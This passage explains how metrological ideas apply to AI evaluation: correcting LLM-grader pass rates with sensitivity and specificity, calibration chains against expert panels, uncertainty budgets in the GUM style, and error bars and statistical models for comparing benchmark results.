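A grader's verdict on a single answer is a class label, such as "correct" or "harmful". The VIM calls this a *nominal property*, meaning a property with no magnitude. It uses "measurement" only for quantities and "examination" for determining a nominal property. While drafting the next edition, JCGM (2021) asked its member organisations whether to extend "measurement" to nominal properties, received strong opinions on both sides, and kept the definition unchanged. NIST already uses "measurement" for both quantities and nominal properties.

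ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), or ISO 33406, gives practical guidance to producers of materials such as certified plant species. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, explain that it distinguishes two cases. If a label depends on measured quantities, as "hard water" depends on the amount of calcium and magnesium, those measurements need ordinary traceability. If it depends on a comparison with an example or reference data, the producer should state which example or data. ISO 33406 doesn't count the second kind of link as metrological traceability. Possolo and colleagues, by contrast, allow that a label can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community accepts, though never to the SI.

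AI tests involve both comparisons of quantities and comparisons with examples. A grader might call medical advice harmful because the recommended dose is above a published limit, or because the advice resembles examples in a rulebook. In the second case, the evaluators should at least publish the examples.

A label can't have a "plus or minus", so its reliability must be expressed another way. Bilson and colleagues propose giving a probability for every possible label. In an example from Possolo and colleagues, a laboratory reports that one position in a strand of DNA is adenine with 93% probability and divides the other 7% among the three alternatives. An annex to ISO 33406 also covers measures of how well a test assigns labels, two of which are useful for graders. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it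 rejects. Each verdict is a label, but the share of correct answers is a quantity, which evaluators can estimate using these two rates.

### From a pass rate to a corrected score

A chain for an AI test could have four levels. The top level is a written reference procedure that defines a correct answer, gives examples and says how to settle disagreements. A panel of experts applies it to a few hundred answers. Trained human raters, who cost less, mark a few thousand, including some the panel has marked. An automated grader marks every answer, including some the raters have marked.

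Suppose first that the evaluators leave out the raters and calibrate the grader directly against the panel. The panel marks 300 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and finds 200 correct and 100 wrong. The grader passes 190 of the 200 correct answers, so its sensitivity is 0.95. It rejects 80 of the 100 wrong ones, so its specificity is 0.80. It then marks 10,000 answers from the same model and passes 7,000, or 70%.

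These passes include 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then:

0.70 = 0.95 × θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 66.7%

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6,333 | 333 | 6,667 |
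| Wrong answers | 667 | 2,667 | 3,333 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

(The rows don't quite add up because of rounding.) Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders. The earlier grader, which rejects one correct answer in twenty and never accepts a wrong one, is the special case with a specificity of 1.

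The size and direction of the error depend on the model's true accuracy. With these rates, a model that is right 30% of the time gets a pass rate of 42.5%, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets 87.5%. Pass rates are too high for models whose true score is below 80% and too low for models above it. The true gap of 60 points between these two models shrinks to 45.

If the evaluators add the trained raters to the chain, they apply the correction twice. Suppose the rates of 0.95 and 0.80 come from a comparison with the raters, so that 66.7% is the share of answers the raters would accept. If the raters accept 98% of the answers the panel considers correct and reject 95% of those it considers wrong, the second correction gives (0.667 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.95 − 1), or 66.3%. The change is small because the raters' two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but the evaluators must still add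 the uncertainty of the second comparison.

The calibration formula can give impossible values. If the grader passed only 15% of a model's answers, the formula would give −6.7%, because a grader with a specificity of 0.80 should pass about 20% even if every answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero, but with thousands of answers, a clearly negative value is a sign that the grader's error rates have changed.

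The panel alone also gives 66.7%, since it found 200 of 300 answers correct, but that result is uncertain by about 5.3 points either way. Adding the grader's 10,000 verdicts reduces the uncertainty to 4.6 points, a modest gain that disappears with a worse grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and found none accurate enough to improve on using the human votes directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even a fairly small grader was good enough. Evaluators could save far more work by reusing one calibration for every new model, but only if the grader makes the same errors on all of them.

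### Four AI graders and fifteen counselling experts

A recent study of simulated counselling suggests that graders don't always do so. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used 18 sessions in Japanese in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. Three versions of the counsellor each talked to six simulated clients with problems at work. Fifteen counselling experts rated the transcripts from 1 to 5 on overall quality and four specific skills, without knowing which counsellor was which. Eight to ten experts rated each transcript, and four AI graders each rated every transcript three times.

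All four graders rated overall quality above the experts' average, by between 1.17 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 1.93 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They also overrated how well the counsellor handled clients' arguments against change, a skill called "softening sustain talk". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more than a point too high on this skill, and the other two were slightly less than a point too high. The differences were small on some other skills. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's rating for how well the counsellor treated the client as a partner was within a tenth of a point of the experts' average.

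The average scores for overall quality show that a grader's error can vary, so evaluators can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 1.5 points.

| Counsellor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, minimal instructions | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured instructions | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
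| Claude 3 Opus, structured instructions | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

The experts thought GPT-4-turbo was a better counsellor with structured instructions than with minimal ones. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored it lower with structured instructions. Subtracting GPT-5.5's average excess of 1.53 points leaves 3.08 for minimal instructions and 2.61 for structured ones, which is still the wrong order. Gemini 3.5 Flash got the order right, but it gave every session with Claude 3 Opus the top mark of 5 in all three runs, so no correction can recover the differences between those sessions.

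The graders' written reasons suggest why they disagreed with the experts. The graders often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, whereas the experts complained about directive counselling and shallow responses to the client's feelings. Repeating the grading wouldn't have exposed the problem, since a grader can give nearly the same score each time and still be far from the experts.

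The study is small, with only one session for each pairing of counsellor and client, all generated in April 2024 with models that are now old. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so there was little sustain talk to soften. The experts weren't trained to apply the scales in the same way, they included some of the study's co-authors, and their individual ratings differed widely. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore don't treat the panel as an error-free standard. The exact offsets may not hold elsewhere, but the reversed order is a good reason not to assume that the offset is constant.

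### Reusing a calibration on new models

Lee and colleagues' formula assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration sample and the test, though the share of correct answers may differ. Evaluators can't always check this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs from two human reviewers, but the 164 labelled pairs did not, and the study calls applying the rates to those pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

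Suppose the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 is used on a new model that is also right 66.7% of the time but writes more convincingly, so the grader rejects only 60% of its wrong answers. The new model's pass rate is 76.7%, compared with 70% for the old one. The old correction changes the new model's rate to 75.6%. Because it divides the gap between the pass rates by 0.75, the correction increases the false difference between two equally good models from 6.7 to 8.9 points.

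Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

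| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model, same formula | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Adjustment from an expert-marked sample of each model's answers | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true value. The last method, PPI++, at least got the direction right. In its simplest form, PPI++ takes the difference between the grader's pass rate and the true share of correct answers on a marked sample, and subtracts it from the grader's pass rate on the full test. This is like subtracting 1 g from a scale's reading near one load. It works if the sample comes from the model under test. The same adjustment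 would be wrong for a much better or worse model even if the grader's error rates stayed the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer the other formula. In practice, changing error rates seem to be the greater danger, and a fresh sample for each model protects against both problems.

Biology was an unusually bad case. In mathematics, Fiedler found J values of 0.40 and 0.52, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the two models were practically equal. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, and warns that finding no clear difference does not prove that a shared calibration is safe.

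Other studies suggest why the error rates change. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that LLM graders may overlook errors that models of their own family often make, and may mistake good presentation for good content. The error rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders with a basic prompt were right 96.6% of the time overall but only 61.8% of the time on ambiguous cases. Those cases made up roughly 8% of the verdicts but 88% of the errors, so a model that gave twice as many ambiguous answers would nearly double the grader's error rate.

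A grader can also look better or worse depending on the calibration sample. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a grader that checks database queries written by AI. The grader's agreement with human markers was no better than chance on 234 cases it had flagged as faulty, but moderate on 200 questions chosen at random. When the researchers changed the prompt to stop it from flagging too many queries, it flagged too few. In metrological terms, changing the prompt adjusted the instrument, so its old error rates no longer applied.

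The safest policy is to have experts mark some answers from each new model. The sample needn't be large to catch a serious change. Suppose the experts find 50 wrong answers from the convincing model above. If the grader's specificity were still 0.80, it would reject about 40 of them, give or take 6, but it will reject only about 30. At the old model's accuracy, the experts would have to mark about 150 answers to find 50 wrong ones.

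### When experts disagree or know less than the system

All these corrections treat the experts' verdicts as true. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. On four of the five scales in the counselling study, differences between sessions accounted for only 20 to 26% of the variation in individual experts' ratings, and on the fifth, softening sustain talk, they accounted for 3%. Averaging over many experts gives much steadier ratings, but the average was still unreliable on the fifth scale.

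Training raters may help, but Kiuchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters trained for about 40 hours and still agreed only fairly well on some scales. The alternative is to put the written procedure at the top of the chain. Possolo and colleagues note that the reference for some quantities is a conventionally agreed method, and Rockwell hardness works this way. Disagreement between experts who follow the procedure then adds to the uncertainty of one link. Critics can still object that the procedure defines good counselling badly, and calibration cannot resolve that objection.

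A panel of AI graders would be cheaper than a panel of experts and might agree more closely, but its members may share the same errors, as BIPM's worn cylinders did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven rating tasks it compared, though some of those labels may have been wrong.

When a system knows more than the experts who provide the reference judgments, the experts' mistakes can carry over into its result, even if the calibration chain is unbroken and properly documented. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, and the experts misjudge one answer in ten, whether it is correct or not. They accept 88.4% of its answers. A perfect grader would pass 98%, but measured against the experts it would seem to accept most of the wrong answers, because most of the answers the experts reject are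 correct. Its apparent specificity would be only 0.16, and the formula would "correct" the accurate 98% down to 88.4%.

### References that don't depend on opinion

For some tasks, evaluators can use a reference that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the answer.

| Reference | What a success establishes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Executable check | The program gave the required output for every input tried | Inputs and requirements that the tests don't cover |
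| Formal proof | The statement follows from the stated definitions and axioms | A formal statement that differs from what people meant |
| Measured outcome | A certain result followed when people used the system | Other causes, chance and a change of circumstances |

Executable checks are the cheapest of these. To check a bug fix, a computer runs the repaired program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the required ones. Suppose that 435 of 500 fixes pass, but engineers examine 100 of the passing fixes and find 8 that break something the tests don't cover. If the tests never reject a good fix, the corrected score is about 80% (0.92 × 435 ≈ 400 of 500 fixes). This correction again relies on experts, but an engineer can show that a fix is faulty without being able to write a better one. The engineer only has to produce an input on which the fix fails, and anyone can run the program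 to confirm it.

A formal proof covers every case. Someone writes the claim in a precise language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Because a program checks the proof, this reference still works when the proof is far too long for any human to read and the system is better at mathematics than its examiners. People still have to check that the formal claim is the one they intended. For instance, a theorem about all programs that meet a condition is trivially true if a mistake in the definition means no program can meet it. Most of what people ask AI systems to do, including counselling, can't be stated formally.

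Measured outcomes are closest to what buyers and patients care about, and some, such as the hours a task takes, have SI units. For counselling, researchers could record whether real clients felt better or changed what they wanted to change. Experts would no longer have to agree on what empathy is, though somebody would still have to define "better". But outcomes take time to measure, and the developer may have retired the systems being compared before the results are ready. Outcomes are also noisy. If 60% of clients improve with one system and 65% with another, researchers need about 1,500 clients in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. They also have to assign clients at random, or they may repeat the error seen in the pneumonia program, where an effect of intensive care appeared to be an effect of asthma.

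Outcomes may therefore be more useful for calibrating the experts than for testing every new model. If researchers recorded several hundred counselling sessions and followed the clients for a year, they could find out which of the panel's ratings predict improvement, and how well. The panel would then be an intermediate link in the chain, because its ratings would have a known relation to something clients care about. A new system with an unfamiliar style of counselling could still weaken that relation, so researchers would have to repeat the study from time to time.

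## Stating the uncertainty of an AI test result

Once experts have estimated how often an automated grader makes mistakes, evaluators can correct a model's pass rate, for example from 70% to 66.7%. A buyer still doesn't know how far the corrected rate might be from the true one. Other questions or another prompt might have led to a different score, the grader's error rates are only estimates, and the model may have seen some of the questions during training.

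Laboratories combine uncertainties like these into a single figure using the method in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), or GUM, which seven international organisations first prepared in 1993. The current edition counts some computations as measurements and allows the measured object to be virtual, so AI models fit its definition. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source of uncertainty can break a traceability chain or lead to a wrong decision about whether something meets its specification.

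### The method on a shop scale

The cheese on the shop scale weighed 1,000 g ± 0.8 g, and the GUM method explains the 0.8 g. It starts with a measurement model, an equation y = f(x₁, …, xₙ) that calculates the measurand y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ. For the cheese, it is:

mass = reading for the cheese − reading for the test weight + certified mass of the test weight

Both readings were 1,001 g, so the mass is 1,001 − 1,001 + 1,000 = 1,000 g.

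Each input then needs a *standard uncertainty*, written u, which is its uncertainty as a standard deviation. A *Type A* evaluation finds it by applying statistics to repeated observations. If ten readings on a finer scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 g, their average has a standard uncertainty of 0.3/√10, or about 0.1 g. A *Type B* evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. The shop scale rounds to the nearest gram, so a reading can be off by up to 0.5 g either way, with every error in that range equally likely. The standard deviation of this flat distribution is half its width divided by √3, or 0.29 g for each reading. The test weight may be off by up to 0.05 g, and the same calculation gives it a standard uncertainty of 0.03 g.

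With only ten observations, the standard deviation from a Type A evaluation is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so a Type B evaluation based on a good certificate may be more reliable.

The next step is to find each input's *sensitivity coefficient* c, the amount by which the result changes when that input increases by one unit. For the cheese, these are 1 or −1. If the errors are independent, the squares of the contributions add up:

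u(y)² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + … + (cₙuₙ)²

This gives 0.29² + 0.29² + 0.03² ≈ 0.17, so the standard uncertainty of the mass is 0.41 g. Multiplying it by a coverage factor k, usually 2, gives the *expanded uncertainty* U, here 0.8 g. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the range from y − U to y + U covers about 95% of the plausible values.

When the errors in two inputs are correlated, the sum needs another term, 2c₁c₂u₁u₂r, where r is the correlation. Suppose evaluators average a model's corrected scores on ten benchmarks, and one calibration of the grader contributes 2 points of uncertainty to each. If the errors were independent, the average would be uncertain by 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. But all ten scores share the calibration's error, so the average is still uncertain by 2 points. Shared errors can also cancel. If the shop scale shows 3 g too much for every load, the error disappears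 when someone subtracts one reading from another.

### A budget for a 500-question test

Metrologists list the inputs and their contributions in an *uncertainty budget*. The one below has invented inputs. A grader passes 350 of a model's 500 answers. The measurand is the share of questions of this kind that the model would answer correctly if it had never seen them, averaged over reasonable prompts and settings. The measurement model is:

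score = pass rate after the grader correction + prompt effect + settings effect − inflation from leaks

The grader again has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80.

The standard uncertainty of the pass rate is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or 2.05 points. The correction divides the pass rate by 0.75, so the sensitivity coefficient is 1/0.75 and the contribution is 2.7 points.

To calibrate the grader, experts marked about 120 correct and 400 wrong answers from a separate batch, which gives its sensitivity and specificity a standard uncertainty of 0.02 (two points) each. The corrected score falls by 0.89 points if the sensitivity is one point higher than estimated, and rises by 0.44 points if the specificity is. The two rates therefore contribute 1.8 and 0.9 points to the score's standard uncertainty, or 2.0 points together (√(1.8² + 0.9²)).

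The evaluators have no repeated observations of the effect of leaked questions, so they rely on what they know about the model's training data. They judge that leaks inflated the score by 0 to 6 points. They subtract the middle of that range, 3 points, from the score, which leaves an uncertainty of 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Laboratories normally correct for a known error instead of only widening the interval, because widening it leaves the best estimate biased.

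| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Type | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) | Contribution squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (choice of questions) | 70% | 2.05 | A | 1.33 | 2.7 | 7.47 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 95% | 2.0 | A | −0.89 | 1.8 | 3.16 |
| Grader's specificity | 80% | 2.0 | A | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Prompt format | 0 | 1.5 | A | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Run settings | 0 | 1.0 | A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
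| Inflation from leaks | 3 | 1.7 | B | −1 | 1.7 | 3.00 |
| Total | | | | | 4.2 | 17.67 |

(The squares come from unrounded contributions.) The corrected score is 66.7 − 3 = 63.7%, and its expanded uncertainty is 2 × 4.2 = 8.4 points. The evaluators would report 64% ± 8 points (k = 2).

Someone who considered only the uncertainty from the choice of questions and made no corrections would report 70% ± 4. If a safety policy requires extra safeguards above 60%, that result would seem to show that they are required. A result of 64% ± 8 would not, because its range includes values below 60%.

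A longer test would shrink only one of the six rows in the uncertainty budget. With 5,000 questions, the naive result would be 70% ± 1.3, but the full budget would give 64% ± 6.6. The evaluators might do better to write new questions that cannot have leaked, or to have experts mark more answers.

### Counting run-to-run noise once

A model's output is usually partly random, so its score changes from run to run. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for evaluation statistics, reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. An evaluator who sees the corrected score move by 1.6 points between runs may want to add a row for this variation to the uncertainty budget.

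That would count the same noise twice. Each of the 500 verdicts depends both on how hard the question is for the model and on the luck of that run, so the 2.7 points in the top row already include the luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score accordingly:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions

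In the example, the sum in brackets is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Suppose 0.14 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.07 from luck. Luck alone then moves the pass rate by √(0.07/500), or 1.2 points, which becomes 1.6 points after the grader correction. An extra row for luck would count it twice, wrongly raising the total from 4.2 to 4.5 points.

Evaluators have to take this into account for the prompt and the settings too. Suppose they run the test with many reasonable prompt formats, and the corrected scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the format contributes √(2.2² − 1.6²), or 1.5 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 points across reasonable settings, such as time limits and software versions, the same calculation shows that the settings contribute 1.0 point.

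These two values apply to a test with one format and one group of settings. Averaging over nine formats would reduce the 1.5 points to 0.5. If the measurand's definition includes the exact prompt, the value in the row becomes zero, but the result then applies only to that prompt.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses its most likely word, removes the random variation between runs but also changes the measurand. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. If a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test varies evenly from one third on the hardest question to 100% on the easiest, its expected score is 66.7%. At temperature zero, it gets every question right where that chance was above one half and the rest wrong, so it scores 75%.

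### How large the real effects are

Published measurements suggest that the invented values are not exaggerated. In robot tests by Yang and colleagues, changing one setting moved a success rate by about 5 points, and different groups' results for the same policy differed by up to 14 points. Such numbers may not carry over to language models.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical language model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported ±4 should be between about ±7 and ±10. The ±8 in the worked budget is in that range, but this doesn't confirm the budget's individual rows.

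Evaluators can't look up such values in a handbook, as an engineer can for the thermal expansion of copper. The effect of a prompt format depends on the model and the test, and both change quickly. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on NIST's website by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists as open questions how sensitive benchmark results are to the prompt and how evaluators should find and quantify sources of uncertainty. For now, evaluators have to vary the prompt and the settings themselves, at least on a sample of the questions.

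### When simulation replaces the formula

The sum of squares works well if the result changes roughly in proportion to each input and the total error roughly follows a bell curve. JCGM (2008) describes the more general *Monte Carlo method*. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. The standard deviation of the simulated scores is the standard uncertainty, and the range containing the middle 95% of them is the interval.

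JCGM recommends simulation when the conditions for the formula don't hold, or when it's hard to tell whether they do. It also uses simulation to check the formula, and accepts the formula if the two results agree closely enough for the purpose. The difference is too small to matter in either example here. For the cheese, the two rounding errors combined have a triangular distribution, whose middle 95% extends 0.78 g either way, compared with 0.82 g from the formula. For the 500-question test, the simulated interval would be about ±8.2 points instead of ±8.4.

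The formula does much worse with a bad grader. The grader correction divides by Youden's J, which was only 0.09 for one of the models Fiedler tested. Suppose that J has a standard uncertainty of 0.04. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies the result by about 11, but the right factor is 20 if J is really 0.05 and 7.7 if it is 0.13. Errors in the two directions have very different effects, which a single sensitivity coefficient can't express.

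Scores close to 100% are a more common problem. If a model gets 499 of 500 questions right, the formula gives 99.8% ± 0.4, a range that ends at 100.2%. A simulation with a distribution that stops at 100% gives a range from about 98.9% to just under 100%. Because this range is lopsided, evaluators should report both ends instead of a single "plus or minus" figure.

### Error bars for benchmarks

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote about error bars in November 2024, when most question-and-answer benchmarks were still reported without them. Miller asked evaluators to imagine that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a vast pool of similar ones. This assumption lets evaluators treat a count of correct answers as an estimate of an underlying skill, and it justifies the square-root formula in the top row of the budget.

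The formula has to change when questions come in groups. The multilingual benchmark MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions, which are 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. A model that gets a problem wrong in English will probably also get it wrong in French, so the 2,500 answers provide less information than answers to 2,500 independent questions would. Allowing for the groups raised Miller's standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

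In February 2026, NIST took up the idea of a pool of questions in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that a single accuracy figure can be used to estimate two different quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates can be almost the same, but their uncertainties differ because only the uncertainty of generalised accuracy has to account for which questions were chosen for the benchmark.

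The numbers from the worked example show how much this matters. With a variance of 0.14 between questions and 0.07 from luck, and leaving aside the grader and all other effects, the expanded uncertainties of the 70% are:

| What the 70% stands for | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±2.4 points | ±0.7 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±4.1 points | ±3.4 points |

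The usual formula gives an uncertainty of ±4.1 percentage points for one answer per question, which is right for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Asking each of the 500 questions ten times leaves little uncertainty about how well the model does on them, but barely reduces the uncertainty about how it would do on others. As NIST points out, two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalised accuracy.

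Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate generalised accuracy with *generalised linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, a GLMM is like the Rasch model, except that it treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. "Mixed" means that it combines a fixed capability for each AI model with random question difficulties. The generalised accuracy is the chance of a correct answer, averaged over the whole curve. For example, if an AI model's capability is 1 and the difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it has a 73% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, but its generalised accuracy is about 67%.

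NIST tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the GLMM's accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. One likely reason is that the GLMM uses all 22 models' answers to estimate how much the questions vary in difficulty. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which evaluators can partly check against the data. According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a blog post about the report, GLMMs are most suitable when a benchmark isn't very large or when evaluators test many AI models.

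A GLMM also helps evaluators decide whether to spend their budget on more questions or more attempts at each question. On two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies, a group of models averaged about 83%. NIST found that the models' results varied more between questions on the penguin task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. Extra questions would therefore be more useful for the penguin task, and repeated attempts for the fallacy task. A GLMM's estimates of question difficulty can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they correlated only weakly with the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. AI models and people may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong.

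### The uncertainty of a verdict

The GUM deals almost entirely with quantities, so it offers little help with the uncertainty of a single verdict. Bilson and colleagues want to use their lists of label probabilities to extend the GUM to programs that assign labels, such as automated graders.

Doubt about a label can come from errors in the training data, inputs that don't contain enough information to decide, the choice of program, the values of the program's internal parameters, or errors in the new input. Evaluators would struggle to separate these sources for a grader built on a large language model, but they can still check whether its final probabilities are reliable.

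A single number is a convenient summary of the list of probabilities. The most common choice is *entropy*, which is 0 when one label is certain and, in its scaled form, 1 when all labels are equally likely. Bilson and colleagues compare two cases with six possible labels. In the first, the leading label has a probability of 50% and the other five have 10% each, which gives an entropy of 0.84. In the second, the leading label again has 50% but the second label has 46%, and the entropy is 0.50. A measure based only on the leading label gives 0.60 for both. They recommend using the full list for further calculations because any single number loses information.

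This can make a large difference to a score. Suppose a grader assigns 300 answers a 95% probability of being correct, 100 answers a 65% probability and the last 100 a 5% probability. If it passes every answer above 50%, the score is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected 355 correct answers (285 + 65 + 5), or 71%. If the errors are independent, the doubt about individual verdicts adds a standard uncertainty of only 1.3 percentage points. But the grader's probabilities have to be right on average, and an overconfident grader's errors all go in the same direction.

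Bilson and colleagues tested the approach on satellite images of a 20 km square in Scotland, where a program assigned each pixel to forest, cropland, grassland or settlement. After training on a tenth of the pixels from 2020, the program mislabelled 1.2% of the remaining pixels from that year and 5.7% of those from 2021. Its probabilities also became less certain in 2021, as a user would want when conditions change. The test was fairly easy, though. The reference labels came from earlier maps, and the researchers kept only pixels that had stayed the same for three years and that an earlier program had labelled with more than 95% probability.

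### A smaller budget for comparing two models

Suppose a second model, B, takes the same 500-question test as model A, and the grader passes 74% of B's answers. After the grader correction, B leads by 5.3 points (4/0.75). If each score had an independent uncertainty of 8.4 points, the difference would be uncertain by about 12 points (√2 × 8.4), and the comparison would be almost useless.

But the two models share many of the errors, and subtracting one score from the other removes them, as subtraction removed the constant 3 g error of the shop scale. If the test contains unusually hard questions, for example, both scores fall. Evaluators should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the differences on individual questions. Suppose both models pass 320 questions, only A passes 30, only B passes 50, and neither passes 100. B's lead in the pass rate depends on the 80 questions where the verdicts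 differ. The standard uncertainty of that lead is 1.8 points, or 2.4 after the correction, compared with 3.8 if the models had taken separate tests. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance. It works as long as the models tend to fail the same questions.

The other rows need new values as well:

| Source | Contribution for A alone (points) | Contribution for B's lead over A (points) |
|---|---|---|
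| Choice of questions | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Grader | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt format | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Run settings | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Leaked questions | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The grader adds almost no uncertainty to the comparison, but only if its error rates are the same for both models, which experts would have to check. The prompt, settings and leaks matter only as far as they affect the two models differently, and the values here are again invented. B leads by 5.3 ± 5.7 points, so it may not be better. An evaluator who counted only the top row would have reported 5.3 ± 4.7 points and concluded that B was better.

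If only B's developer is likely to have trained on leaked questions, the effects of the leaks on the two scores no longer cancel. The evaluators would have to subtract 3 points from B's lead, which leaves 2.3 ± 6.4.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a check on such comparisons, taken from earlier work by Kaplan. Evaluators compare two sets of answers from the same model, so the true difference is zero. If the method still shows a clear difference, its stated uncertainty is too small or something in the test has changed.

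Leaderboards need more care because they compare many models at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, ranked six models on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Six models form 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be 0.75 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about which model is better are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

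### Errors that don't fit into a budget

The most serious objection to a budget is that it can include only the errors somebody has thought of. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions and nobody suspects it, the budget has no row for the error, and repeating the test doesn't reveal it. Metrologists accept that a result with a small stated uncertainty can still be far off, because they take an uncertainty to describe what people know about the result. They therefore compare the result with those from other methods and revise the measurement model when the disagreement is too large. For example, if fresh questions written to the same specification gave 48% ± 6 instead of 64% ± 8, the 16-point gap would exceed the 10 points that the two uncertainties allow together (√(6² + 8²)), and at least one of the budgets would have to be wrong.

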